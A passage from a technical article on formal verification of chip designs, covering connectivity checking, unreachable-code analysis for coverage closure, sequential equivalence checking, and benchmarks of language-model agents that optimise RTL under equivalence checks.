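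The proofs found about 100 bugs in the first project, which was a new design, and 40 in the next, which had the same structure with upgraded functions. Ranerup and Handover don't say how serious the bugs were or how many simulation would have caught. They also can't compare the total effort with simulation, because the team checked far more than it had planned. Writing the properties by hand had previously taken several person-months, while the scripts generated hundreds in a few seconds.

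Ranerup and Handover attribute the success to regular, machine-readable specifications, which allowed scripts to create the properties, and to properties that spanned so few clock cycles that an engine could prove them on the full design. Eight large subsystems contained circuits for testing their own memories, and wiring them in eight different ways would have taken eight times the effort. To keep the specifications regular, the team generated identical test circuits for all blocks.

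The engineers were "by no means experts in formal verification", and Ranerup and Handover conclude that such expertise matters little for this work. The team did need to know the design well and understand assertions. Clock checks took the most time to write, and engineers reviewed example waveforms to confirm that properties spanning several cycles expressed what they intended. Handover worked for Mentor, which supplied the tool, so the team may have had more help than most users.

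### Results at a Cadence customer

Ju, an engineer at Cadence, supported the unnamed customer in 2013. The customer's earlier projects had used 10 to 15 types of simulation test for connections, and building the test environment took two to three months. With the formal tool, the team finished the first test case in about a day and all 15 in less than a month. The time saved was critical because the details of the connections were often complete only two months before the design was due to be finished. Up to half of the test signals could change between projects, and the team could handle these changes by editing the spreadsheet.

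One of the bugs was a block that should have used clock A but received clock B. The two clocks were identical in normal operation, so the directed tests passed. The difference appeared only when one clock was off, a case the tests didn't cover but the formal engine did. Ju also says no connection bug had escaped the checks in the projects completed so far, though the customer was still early in using the method.

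### What people still decide

Much of the work in checking connections is deciding what should connect to what, as OpenTitan's connection test plan shows. lowRISC, the non-profit company that runs OpenTitan, publishes the plan and keeps the tables in 26 CSV files covering clocks, resets, power, debug access and other subjects. A single OpenTitan command runs them through Jasper.

One entry concerns the clock manager, which can stop the clock of an idle block. It has an idle input for each of four cryptographic blocks. By convention, bit 0 comes from AES, bit 1 from HMAC, bit 2 from KMAC and bit 3 from OTBN. All four blocks call this output `idle_o`. If someone swapped the wires from AES and HMAC, every input would still be connected to an `idle_o` output, but the clock manager might stop AES in the middle of an operation.

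In another entry, a signal for responding to security alerts goes to eight blocks, including AES and KMAC but not HMAC. An app can prove that the signal reaches those eight blocks, but a person who understands the chip's security has to decide whether HMAC should receive it too.

The plan contains copying errors. One entry's name and test refer to the reset `rst_lc_io_div2_n`, but its description refers to the reset of an unrelated serial block. Another entry describes a reset manager signal as connected to itself. These errors don't affect the proofs, because Jasper reads the CSV files and not the descriptions. A similar error in a CSV row would usually cause a failure, because the row wouldn't match the RTL.

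A row missing from the table doesn't cause any check to fail. At Marvell, Ikram and colleagues looked for missing rows by inserting faults into connections, fixing signals at 0 or 1 or inverting them. Each fault should make at least one check fail. In one module, the checks detected 240 of 243 faults, and the other three revealed that a clock signal, `clk_obs`, was in the RTL but not in the table. This method can't find a connection missing from both the RTL and the table, because there is no wire in which to insert a fault.

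An ordinary table also can't reveal an extra connection, such as a debug signal that reaches a block it shouldn't. Ikram and colleagues therefore check that certain paths don't exist, for example that no chip input passes data straight to an output. An unexpected connection may still be acceptable. At Microsemi, according to Verification Academy, the app found two analog sources driving the same destination. The designers said this was allowed as long as the two were never on at the same time, so the engineers had to check that condition instead.

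### Extracting the table from an existing design

When no table exists, an app can extract one from the RTL, a process Cadence calls reverse connectivity. In Jasper, one command finds candidate connections between two blocks and another saves them as a CSV file. The extracted table may need cleaning up. In *Jasper Gold formal connectivity verification*, anurag7883 complained of a table with separate rows for one bit of a signal and for a two-bit range that included it.

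The extracted table is most useful when the original design works and engineers then modify it. Cadence lists several sources of accidental changes, including late fixes and added test or power-saving circuits. If such a change breaks a connection, the new RTL no longer matches the table and the app reports a failure.

But the method can't detect an error in the original design. Suppose an analog block's `mode` input should come from `cfg_a`, but the original RTL connects it to `cfg_b`. The extracted row names `cfg_b`, and the app generates this property:

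```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) analog.mode == cfg_b);
```

The original design passes, as does every revision that keeps the mistake. If an engineer later corrects the wire, the app reports a failure.

In *SoC Verification of Analog IP Integration through Automated, Formal-Based, Rule-driven Spec Generation*, Palaniswamy, Kalyanaraman and colleagues used extraction on a design with about 25 analog blocks at the chip company Synaptics. They assumed the original design had undiscovered faults. After extracting a table, they reviewed it briefly, corrected the obvious problems and extracted it again to produce a "golden" version. The work took 3 to 4 hours, compared with 120 to 160 for the old manual process.

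They also claim that repeated runs on later versions will expose any faults left in the original. This is doubtful because a later run exposes the fault in the `cfg_b` example only if someone happens to change that wire and then recognizes that the table is wrong.

The manual review is therefore the main chance to find an original error. Palaniswamy and colleagues say an analog block has 100 ports on average, so 25 blocks would have about 2,500. Even if the engineers had spent all four hours on the review, they would have had less than six seconds per port. A more careful review would compare each row with the block's documentation, but the team had turned to extraction because the documentation was often poor or out of date.

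## Proving which code can never be reached

Unreachability apps look for code that no test could run, whereas the apps for registers and connections generate assertions and look for violations. Such unreachable code may be harmless, or it may be the result of a mistake.

### What simulation coverage measures

A simulator can record which parts of the RTL its tests exercise. Each part on its list is a coverage target, and coverage is the percentage of targets that the tests have hit. Mentor Graphics' *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015), a conference tutorial, describes the main kinds:

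| Kind of coverage | What the tests must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Line (or statement) | Run each statement | Run `q <= d` at least once |
| Branch | Take each branch of every `if` and `case` | Enter both `if (!rstn)` and its `else` |
| Condition | Give each term of a decision both values | For `if (ce && we)`, set each signal to 0 and to 1 |
| Signal change (or toggle) | Change each bit in both directions | Change `ff_a` from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 |
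| State machine | Enter each state and make each transition | Enter `S2`, then go from `S2` to `S3` |

The simulator finds all these targets in the RTL by itself. Engineers can add functional coverage targets, which describe situations they want the tests to produce, such as two writes in a row.

Full coverage shows only that the tests ran all the code. In *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi describe a state machine with 100% code coverage that could stay in one state for longer than the three cycles its requirements allowed. Gaps in coverage are more informative, because code that never ran has not been tested. Micron and Microsoft, two of the companies in Mentor Graphics' tutorial, required 100% coverage before approving a design.

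The last few per cent of coverage take the most effort. Early random tests hit many new targets, but later ones mostly repeat what earlier tests did. Cadence says coverage levels off somewhere between 70% and 95%, depending on the design. Some of the remaining targets need a rare combination of events and others are impossible to reach, but simulation can't show which are which. An engineer has to read the RTL around each remaining target and either write a test or justify a waiver.

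A Mentor Graphics tutorial cites a customer's 2011 paper in which waiver analysis for one design took 270 person-weeks and writing the missing tests took another 180. The tutorial allows 15 minutes per target, and at that rate 270 person-weeks would cover about 43,000 targets. Verification Academy's *Close Coverage Faster with Questa One Sim's Unreachability Analysis* still calls reaching coverage goals the largest challenge in verification, affecting 34% of projects.

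### Three possible results

The app reads the RTL and the simulator's coverage results, then generates a cover property for each target that the tests missed. For a line of code, the property describes the conditions under which the line runs. For a signal change, it could be as simple as this:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) $rose(busy));
```

If the engine proves the target unreachable, someone should find out why. If the reason is harmless, the app can add the target to an exclusion file. The simulator reads this list of waivers and stops counting the target. At the chip company Microsemi, a three-hour run produced an exclusion file for one block, and the design team reviewed it. The company estimated that the app had saved about three weeks. Microsoft's engineers confirmed one surprising exclusion by extracting the code and simulating all of the roughly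 64,000 possible cases.

Excluding unreachable code raises the coverage figure without any new tests. Siemens reports that Microsoft's coverage rose from 87% to 97% within hours. If the exclusions account for the whole rise, they removed about a tenth of the targets, and the tests still hit the same number as before.

If the engine can reach the target, it produces an example trace that an engineer can turn into a test. The trace may not be usable as it stands. At Rockwell Automation, the engine reached conditions that simulation had missed, but only through inputs that the interface protocol forbids.

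Goldberg, Maggiore and Simpson, in *Shaping Formal Traces without Constraints*, describe a similar problem with the cryptography engine of a network processor at Ubicom. Five pieces of code remained uncovered because they depended on intermediate values in the Triple DES encryption algorithm that random inputs had failed to produce. The first formal trace took the right intermediate value from an uninitialized register, and the team couldn't reproduce this in simulation.

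The engineers learned the timing of a normal calculation from an existing test. They wrote a cover property that required this timing, a fixed key and the missing intermediate value. Within minutes, the engine found input data that would produce the value. The team put the data into the existing test, calculated the correct output with a separate program and confirmed in simulation that the test hit its target.

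The third possible result is inconclusive, and such a target should stay in the count. Mentor Graphics' tutorial gives full results from Micron and the electronics company Thales, and Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, give them for two OpenTitan blocks:

| Design | Targets checked | Unreachable | Reachable | Inconclusive |
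|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 2,258 | 347 | 1,860 | 51 |
| Thales, 30-minute run | 52,918 | 3,310 | 23,798 | 25,810 |
| Thales, 7-hour run | 52,918 | 3,323 | 27,809 | 21,786 |
| OpenTitan AES | 30 | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| OpenTitan entropy source | 160 | 10 | 94 | 56 |

The Thales runs show why it is unsafe to waive an inconclusive target. The longer run resolved 4,024 targets that were inconclusive in the shorter one, and all but 13 of them were reachable.

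### A state machine with two kinds of dead code

Suppose a block sends data and waits for an acknowledgement. Its state register has 3 bits, and five of the eight possible values have names:

```systemverilog
localparam IDLE = 0, LOAD = 1, SEND = 2, WAIT = 3, RETRY = 4;
logic [2:0] state;

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) state <= IDLE;
  else case (state)
    IDLE:    if (start) state <= LOAD;
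    LOAD:    state <= SEND;
    SEND:    state <= WAIT;
    WAIT:    if (ack)        state <= IDLE;
             else if (error) state <= IDLE;
    RETRY:   state <= SEND;
    default: state <= IDLE;
  endcase
```

After an error, the machine should go from `WAIT` to `RETRY` and send the data again. The designer typed `IDLE` by mistake, so the machine goes to `IDLE` without resending the data, and the data is lost.

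No simulation test runs either of the last two branches. The app therefore generates these two properties, among others:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) state == RETRY);
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) state > RETRY);
```

The second describes the default branch, which runs for the values 5, 6 and 7. The engine starts its search at `IDLE`. After one cycle it can also reach `LOAD`, after two `SEND`, and after three `WAIT`. Every transition from these four states leads to one of them, so the search is complete, and the app reports both properties as unreachable.

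The typing mistake makes other targets unreachable too. `RETRY` is 100 in binary and is the only named state that sets the top bit of the register, so that bit can never change. The transition from `RETRY` to `SEND` can't happen either. But the report doesn't list the missing transition from `WAIT` to `RETRY`, because the simulator takes its list of transitions from the code.

The default branch is a sensible precaution because it returns the machine to `IDLE` if radiation or electrical noise sets the register to 5, 6 or 7. The engine doesn't consider such faults, so an engineer can waive the branch's coverage target and keep the code. If the engineer also waives the targets that depend on `RETRY`, coverage can reach 100% even though the chip never retries.

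An app could apply a general rule that every named state should be reachable. This would catch the mistake, but it would also report states belonging to a feature that the designers had deliberately turned off. To tell the two apart, the app needs a statement of what the machine should do, such as this:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         state == WAIT && error && !ack |=> state == RETRY);
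```

The engine finds a counterexample four clock edges after reset. Once the designer corrects the transition, `RETRY` becomes reachable and the top bit can change, but the default branch stays unreachable.

Sometimes the design already contains an assertion that explains why code is unreachable. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (Mohan, 2026) describes a memory arbiter for an AI chip in which a code generator had added circuits for returning write responses to nine units that only read from memory. An existing assertion prohibited write responses to these units. The code was therefore unnecessary, and the fact that it could not be reached was consistent with what the designers wanted.

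Somebody usually has to review the list of unreachable targets. Mentor Graphics and Micron both estimate the time an app saves by multiplying the number of unreachable targets by 15 minutes, which gives about 87 hours for Micron's 347 targets. The calculation assumes that nobody needs to look at a target after the engine proves it unreachable, but skipping that review would miss the mistake in `WAIT`.

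### Assumptions that are too strict

Each assumption removes some input sequences from the engine's search, which can make a reachable target unreachable but never the reverse. An assumption that is too strict can therefore hide a gap in the tests, while a missing one only leaves extra targets to examine.

Suppose the designer has corrected the state machine, but the block that reports errors isn't ready. An engineer adds a temporary assumption that `error` is always 0:

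```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) !error);
```

The app again reports `RETRY` as unreachable. If the team accepts the waiver and later removes the assumption, the waiver still hides the target. Nobody writes a test for retries, so a mistake in that branch, such as going to `LOAD` instead of `SEND`, can end up in the finished chip.

If the neighbouring block never reports an error but nobody has added the assumption, the engine finds a trace to `RETRY`. An engineer then wastes some time working out that the trace can't occur, but the missing assumption doesn't hide a bug.

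Black boxes are safe for the same reason, since they only add behaviour for the engine to explore. At Ubicom, Goldberg and colleagues turned memories into black boxes and gave the engine only the clocks and the reset state. They left out even the assumptions they already had, so that the app would find only code that was unquestionably dead.

Over-strict assumptions are easy to introduce. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* says that once a project has hundreds of constraints, engineers can no longer foresee how they will combine. In *Discover Over-Constraints by Leveraging Formal Tool*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem at Nvidia in the constraints that control random simulation tests. Some of the over-strict constraints were temporary restrictions from early in a project, some matched an older specification, and others belonged to a single test but had ended up in a shared file.

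A condition that requires `a + b` to exceed 15 can never be true if both variables and their sum have only 4 bits. Ouyang and colleagues convert the test constraints into assumptions and use a formal engine to find values that the tests can never produce. On Nvidia's display block, this took less than three hours on average and revealed several constraints that were too strict.

Such errors are particularly hard to notice if engineers copy the test constraints into an unreachability run. The same mistake keeps the simulation from exercising the code and causes the app to report the code as unreachable.

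Fixing a design in one mode, like adding an assumption, can make reachable code appear unreachable. In *Efficiently Analyzing Unreachable Properties in Configuration-Based Designs with Automated Mode-Aware Coverage Analysis*, Mishra and Jampana studied a unit at Intel that distributes instructions among decoders in either of two modes. Jasper generated about 1,300 cover properties. About 20% were unreachable in the first mode and 15% in the second, but only 45, or less than 4%, were unreachable in both. Waivers based on the first mode alone could have hidden around 200 properties that the second mode can reach. By comparing the modes, the team also found overly strict assumptions and design limitations.

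Liu and colleagues tested their assumptions by relaxing two groups of them, one on legal bus requests and one on the order in which software writes registers. All 12 proofs of unreachability still held.

### Results at Ubicom, Broadcom and Qualcomm

Ubicom's tests had reached 13,710 of the 14,677 blocks of code in its processor core, or 93.4%. In less than two hours, the engine proved that 579 of the other 967 were unreachable. Engineers reviewed these to rule out bugs and found that they were default statements or code for modes not in use. Designers judged another 346 unreachable, which left 42 that needed new tests.

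The designers' 346 judgements are weaker evidence than the 579 proofs. Goldberg and colleagues don't explain why the engine failed to prove the 346 cases. One likely reason is that the team ran most components separately with no assumptions, so the engine had to allow inputs that the rest of the processor never sends.

*Leveraging Jasper UNR App for Code Coverage Signoff* (Khera, 2022), a post on Cadence's website, describes a Broadcom processor core that customers can configure as anything from a tiny microcontroller to a complex audio processor. Code that is dead in one configuration may be essential in another, so handwritten waivers were hard to maintain and reuse as the design changed.

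Broadcom wanted to approve each configuration without writing any custom waivers. The simulator first identifies signals with constant values, and Jasper then checks the remaining targets for unreachable code. The app finished each of six configurations in under an hour, and reviewing coverage took days instead of weeks. Generating new exclusions for each configuration also avoids outdated waivers. But Khera doesn't mention anyone reviewing the code that the app removes from the list, and without that review, a wrong transition like the one in the example would disappear from the report.

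Qualcomm had too many unreachability results for its designers to review one by one, according to SemiWiki's report on a talk by Luv Sampat, an engineer there. The talk was about a family of signal processors used in products from earbuds to data centres. One of the larger configurations has over 200 million coverage targets, and an app may report millions of them as unreachable. Only a designer can decide whether such a result is correct, comes from an assumption that is too strict, or involves a use that the product doesn't support. At 15 minutes each, reviewing a million results would take more than 100 person-years. Engineers resorted to blanket exceptions, which made the analysis less trustworthy and often didn't carry over to the next version of the RTL.

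Qualcomm worked with Synopsys on a feature called Auto-Scale. It divides the targets into small tasks and, for each task, builds a model of only the logic that can affect those targets. A task starts with little memory and gets more if it fails. SemiWiki gives results for two designs, both smaller than the configuration with 200 million targets:

| | 5–10 million targets: before | With Auto-Scale | Over 50 million targets: before | With Auto-Scale |
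|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts the team had to split the design into | 6 | 1 | 26 | 4 |
| Memory | 256 GB | Under 100 GB | Terabytes | 100–500 GB |
| Targets still uncovered | 800,000 | 500,000 | 2.4 million | 900,000 |
| Line coverage | 96% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Condition coverage | 77% | 78% | 62% | 65% |
| Signal-change coverage | 88% | 89% | 70% | 93% |
| State-machine coverage | 55% | 99% | Not given | Not given |

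Sampat attributes the jump in state-machine coverage to analysing all the state machines' logic in one run, whereas the old method split it up. On the larger design, the engineers had rejected the old method's results as too noisy but accepted the new ones. Even so, 900,000 uncovered targets are far too many to examine one at a time.

### Programs that write tests and exclusions

Recent research combines unreachability analysis with programs that choose or write the missing tests. Liu and colleagues worked with functional coverage targets for two OpenTitan blocks, one for AES encryption and one that supplies random numbers. 190 targets remained unreached after thousands of random simulations and 20 more per block that an optimization program chose. A script turned each remaining target into a cover property for Jasper, which took less than a minute on each.

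Only 12 of the 190 targets (6%) were unreachable, compared with 60% of the uncovered code at Ubicom. Much of the difference is probably because engineers write functional targets for situations they expect to occur, while a simulator also lists every default branch and unused mode. Another 20 simulations per block then hit 113 of the remaining targets.

*Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026) examines the targets that an AI agent missed on six designs. Fewer than 7% of these targets needed formal analysis or a change to the test environment. The agent missed most of the rest because it failed to work out the right test, such as a long exchange over a network interface. The agent also drafts exclusion lists, which engineers can review before using.

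Mohan's program, ARGUS, uses a language model to write tests. To find targets it can exclude, it analyses the structure of the code rather than relying on a general formal engine, which Mohan says runs out of capacity on very large designs. Across five designs, including three from OpenTitan, it excluded 21,071 targets. Mohan audited all of them and reports no false exclusions.

That result calls for caution. In all five designs, the number of exclusions equals the number of targets the tests had missed, so ARGUS left nothing inconclusive. The exclusions for OpenTitan's UART include the upper 12 bits of a 24-bit timeout counter. A counter of that width should reach those bits if software sets a long enough timeout, so they may just take a long time to reach.

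Many of the exclusions also apply to only one configuration. Of the 4,120 in the AES block, 4,016 result from Mohan having turned off masking, a defence against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. A team that reused these exclusions with masking turned on would exclude reachable code in a security feature.

Liu and colleagues report coverage both with and without exclusions. For AES, coverage is 96.3% of all targets, or 97.0% after removing the two that Jasper proved unreachable. For one of Mohan's AI chip designs, coverage is 65.4% without exclusions and 100% with them.

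## Using an existing design as the specification

None of the apps described so far could detect that the state machine fails to go from `WAIT` to `RETRY` after an error. Sequential equivalence checking can, if another version of the design makes the right transition. The app generates one property for each output. Together, these properties cover everything the design does at its outputs, far more than a general rule, a register map or a connection table covers.

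### Joining the two designs

The app feeds the same inputs to both designs and compares each pair of corresponding outputs. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, call the combined circuit a sequential miter. Its only output is 1 whenever any pair differs, and the designs are equivalent if that output stays at 0 for every sequence of inputs. The two-copy check for unknown values uses the same arrangement with one design loaded twice.

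Suppose a block adds two 8-bit numbers, `a` and `b`, and keeps the sum in a 16-bit register. A new version uses a 9-bit register and fills the other output bits with zeros:

```systemverilog
// Old version: sum_old has 16 bits
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) sum_old <= 0;
  else     sum_old <= a + b;

// New version: total has 9 bits
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) total <= 0;
  else     total <= a + b;
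assign sum_new = {7'b0, total};

// Generated property
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         sum_old == sum_new);
```

The largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510, and nine bits can hold values up to 511, so the engine proves the property with no assumptions about the inputs. The new version saves seven register bits.

The designer may want to remove the ninth bit too. Whether that is legal depends on which inputs can occur:

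| Assumption | Largest sum | Result with an 8-bit register |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | Fails: 255 + 1 gives 256 in the old version and 0 in the new one |
| `a <= 200 && b <= 100` | 300 | Fails: 200 + 100 gives 300 in the old version and 44 in the new one |
| `a <= 127 && b <= 127` | 254 | Proved |

The last assumption concerns the blocks that send `a` and `b`, so someone has to check it against those blocks. If a sender can produce 200, the proof still succeeds but the chip adds incorrectly. Stricter assumptions permit more drastic changes. If the user assumes that both inputs are always 0, the engine accepts a version with no adder at all. The person or AI optimising the design should therefore not be free to add assumptions without review.

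### Matching signals inside the designs

An engine often can't prove that the outputs agree by considering the outputs alone. Seufert and Scholl show why with an example of retiming, which moves registers across logic to shorten the slowest path or reduce the number of registers. In Verilog, the two versions could be:

```systemverilog
// Old version: the output is s2
s1 <= x1 & x2 & x3;
s2 <= s1;

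// New version: the output is p & q
r1 <= x1;  r2 <= x2;  r3 <= x3;
p  <= r1 & r2;
q  <= r3;
```

After the first two cycles, both outputs equal the value that `x1 & x2 & x3` had two cycles earlier. But if the engine tries induction and assumes only that the outputs agree in the current cycle, it can start from a state in which `r1`, `r2` and `r3` are 1 and every other register is 0. Both outputs are 0 in that state, but in the next cycle the new output is 1 and the old one is still 0. The designs can never reach this state from reset, but the engine needs another fact to rule it out.

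The missing fact is that `s1` always equals `r1 & r2 & r3`. Together with the agreement of the outputs, it forms an inductive invariant, a statement *INV* that meets three conditions:

- *I* ⟹ *INV*: it holds in the initial state.
- *INV* ⟹ *P*: whenever it holds, the outputs agree.
- *INV* ∧ *T* ⟹ *INV′*: if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next, where *T* describes how the registers change.

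Tools look for such facts by simulating both designs and grouping signals that always had the same value. Simulation only suggests the matches, so the engine must prove them. Once it proves that two signals match, it can replace both with one, which makes the remaining proofs smaller. In the example, no signal in the new version carries `r1 & r2 & r3`, so the tool has to create one for the proof.

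A good set of matches makes the problem much easier. Checking a proposed invariant for a retimed design is coNP-complete, as is comparing two circuits without registers. General sequential equivalence checking is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) explains that earlier equivalence tools required both designs to have matching registers. The tools compared only the logic between those registers. This is usually enough to compare RTL with the gates that a synthesis tool made from it, but it is too restrictive for many optimisations. A manual audit in *CktEvo* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that revise RTL, found that the models had merged several state flags into one register and removed intermediate pipeline registers, so the old and new registers no longer matched one to one.

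Many equivalence checkers transform the designs before the proof starts, and a bug in that step could invalidate the result. Seufert and Scholl's method produces a certificate that a separate program can check against the original pair of designs.

### What the user still supplies

The engine needs a starting state for each design. If a register has no reset, the engine may start it at 0 in one version and 1 in the other, then report a difference that the designer's change did not cause. The user can add an assumption that each unchanged register starts with the same value in both versions.

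Retiming can make this harder. Suppose the same signal feeds two registers, one starting at 0 and the other at 1. If a designer replaces them with a single register before the point where the signal branches, no starting value reproduces the old behaviour.

The user must also describe any intended difference in latency, the number of clock cycles before a result appears. If the new adder has an extra pipeline stage, its result arrives one cycle late, and the property becomes:

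```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         ##1 sum_new == $past(sum_old));
```

The app can prove that the new design produces its result exactly one cycle later than the existing design, but someone has to decide whether the rest of the chip will still work with that delay.

The user has to identify the cycles in which an output doesn't matter, such as those in which a data bus's `valid` signal is 0. If the user requires the bus to match in both designs on every cycle, the app rejects harmless changes, but excluding too many cycles makes it accept harmful ones.

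### Clock gating, late fixes and safety checks

Clock gating is one of the most common uses. *AUTOGATE* (2026), a system that uses language models to add clock gating, lists typical rewrites of a register that loads on every cycle:

```systemverilog
q <= d;                  // original
if (q != d) q <= d;      // load only when the value changes
if (en) q <= d;          // load only when en is 1
```

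The version with `q != d` always preserves behaviour, because loading a value that the register already holds changes nothing. The version with `en` may keep an old value when the original would load a new one. It is equivalent only if the difference never reaches an output, so the engine has to examine the logic that uses `q`.

A late bug fix is meant to change behaviour, so the user needs to separate the intended change from accidental ones. A plain comparison of the faulty state machine with the corrected one should fail. If the user assumes that `error` is always 0, the engine should prove the two versions equivalent, which shows that the fix did not change behaviour when there are no errors. The user needs a separate property to check that the machine retries correctly.

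Equivalence checking can also test safety mechanisms. The user inserts a fault into one copy of the design and checks whether the mechanism keeps the outputs correct. A safety manager at the car-parts company Continental said Mentor's app could measure how many faults such mechanisms cover in certain blocks.

### Errors and omissions in the old design

If the old state machine loses data after an error, an equivalent replacement loses it too. An engineer who corrects the mistake in the replacement gets a failure report, just as when a corrected design is checked against a connection table extracted from the faulty one.

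The old design also cannot specify a feature that it lacks. A team adding retries to a chip can check that it still works as before when retries are off, but the old outputs contain no information about how a retry should work. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) sets eight tasks for AI agents that improve existing designs. Some tasks could call for a property that the old design lacked, such as safe transfer of data between clocks, so the benchmark applies its equivalence check only to tasks it declares behaviour-preserving.

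The check can also let an optimiser remove useful logic, such as the state machine's default branch, which the engine classifies as unreachable. Without the branch, the circuit is smaller and passes the check, but the chip loses its protection against radiation.

### Language models that optimise RTL

An optimised design should do exactly what the original did, so nobody needs to write a new specification for it. This would also be true if an AI confined to hardware design did the optimising.

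The best-known example is an AI-generated change to a circuit in Google's TPU, a chip for running AI models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose programs and automated evaluators score them. The system suggested a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a highly optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. The announcement says the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", but doesn't name them or give the savings. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, TPU designers checked that the change was correct. The case resembles the adder example, although neither account confirms that Google used sequential equivalence checking.

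A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said one of its circuit designs was counterintuitive but efficient enough to include in the chip.

*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2026) describes its acceptance procedure in full. Four agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 each apply one clock-gating technique. One splits wide registers into parts that change at different rates. For example, the upper four bits of an 8-bit counter change only when the lower four are all 1, so the upper half needs a clock edge only once every 16 counts.

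When an agent submits a new version, Siemens' SLEC-Pro compares it with the original RTL. If the check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. A version that passes must also reduce power, meet the timing target and add no more than 10% to the area. After ten unsuccessful submissions, the system discards that agent's changes.

Chang and colleagues tested five designs, including two encryption blocks and a small processor, under idle, typical and peak workloads. The agents reduced power by 23.6% on average and at most 59.3%. A commercial power-optimisation tool reduced it by 4.1%, and a single agent without instructions on each technique reduced it by 8.6%. Equivalence checking and synthesis took up most of the running time, which reached 84 minutes for one design and workload.

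All of the agents' final designs were equivalent to the originals because the procedure discards any that aren't. Chang and colleagues don't report how many submissions failed the check or ended inconclusive. They do say the system rejected some of the commercial tool's changes, including those to an AES decoder, because the checker couldn't verify them. Some of those changes may have been correct. Rejecting them is safe, but it gives up some of the possible savings.

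*LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks each candidate for equivalence before measuring its benefits. The system can rewrite either the RTL or the algorithms that turn it into gates. In one processor design, rearranging an adder shortened the longest chain of logic from 65 levels to 45. Across 16 designs, power fell by 13.26% on average and area by 1.23%. Worst negative slack, the amount by which the slowest path misses its deadline, improved by 103.27% on average. An improvement above 100% means that a path that used to miss its deadline now finishes early.

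Gains of this kind depend on the synthesis tool, and an equivalence proof doesn't show whether a change produces them. *Mind the Delta* (2026) cites a test of 43 optimisations by human engineers, of which 24 improved the result with the open-source tool Yosys but only 13 with Synopsys' Design Compiler.

### Failed and inconclusive checks

Some systems use simulation instead of a proof. In *POET*, Ping, Li and colleagues (2026) run the original design on test inputs chosen by a language model, record its outputs, and accept a new version if its outputs match. They report full functional correctness and the lowest power on all 40 designs in a benchmark. "Correct" here means that the new version passed the tests, which would miss any difference they don't exercise.

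Mistakes in optimised RTL are common enough to matter, and simulation tests can miss them. Ping and colleagues cite experiments in which DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, introduced errors in more than 25% of its attempts to optimise RTL. Bhadra inserted faults into 46 designs from RTLLM, a widely used benchmark for writing RTL. The supplied simulation tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults in 72% of the designs, and caught none in three designs.

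Bhadra's formal equivalence check has a depth of 20 clock cycles and a time limit of 60 seconds. Bhadra says the check makes changes in behaviour harder to hide only within that depth. It might miss an agent's change to what a timer does after 1,000 cycles.

A system also needs a rule for inconclusive equivalence checks. *RTLREX* (2026), which recovers high-level RTL, replaces its current version only when a simpler one passes the check. If time runs out, it returns the simplest version it has verified. In *SpecLoop* (2026), one language model writes a specification of an existing design, another rebuilds the RTL from it, and an equivalence checker compares the two designs. If the check is inconclusive, the system rebuilds the RTL. If it is still inconclusive, the system treats the specification as the problem and requests a revision. This rule is more doubtful, because a correct specification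 of a difficult circuit could lead to the same result if the checker needs more time.

### Checking RTL against a C program

The reference can be a C program instead of RTL. Companies often write a C program that computes the right answers before they design the hardware, and some equivalence checkers can compare it with the RTL. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues did this for an arithmetic unit from ARM in *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model* (2016). They used one tool to compare the RTL with a C model and another to compare that model with a higher-level C reference. The second comparison reduced the risk of copying an error from the model.

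*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a C reference to check RTL that language models write from scratch. It splits the C program into functions and has a model write an RTL module for each, starting with the functions that others depend on. The equivalence checker, hw-cbmc, gives the C function and the RTL the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, it returns a counterexample, and a debugging agent has up to 20 attempts to fix the RTL.

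C functions have no clock, so the system has to specify how many cycles the hardware takes to produce its result. A language model works this out from the written specification and also writes the code that sets up the comparison. An error in that code could weaken the check. For example, if the code compared only some of the outputs, the check could miss errors in the others.

Li and colleagues tested 23 modules for floating-point arithmetic, with 20 runs of each. The first attempt passed in 49% of the 460 runs, and 96% passed within 20 fixes. More than half of the 18 remaining failures came from the two modules labelled as sequential, which spread their work over several clock cycles:

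| Module for 8-bit floating-point numbers | Passed on first attempt | Passed within 20 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 95% | 100% |
| Multiplier, sequential | 60% | 80% |
| Adder | 70% | 100% |
| Adder, sequential | 20% | 70% |

*Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (2025) found a similar weakness in optimisation. Language models handled arithmetic well but struggled with complex timing. Both studies used models that have since been surpassed (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in Li and colleagues' study).

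The counterexamples were important to the result. On one module, the debugging agent succeeded in 95% of runs with them and 55% without.

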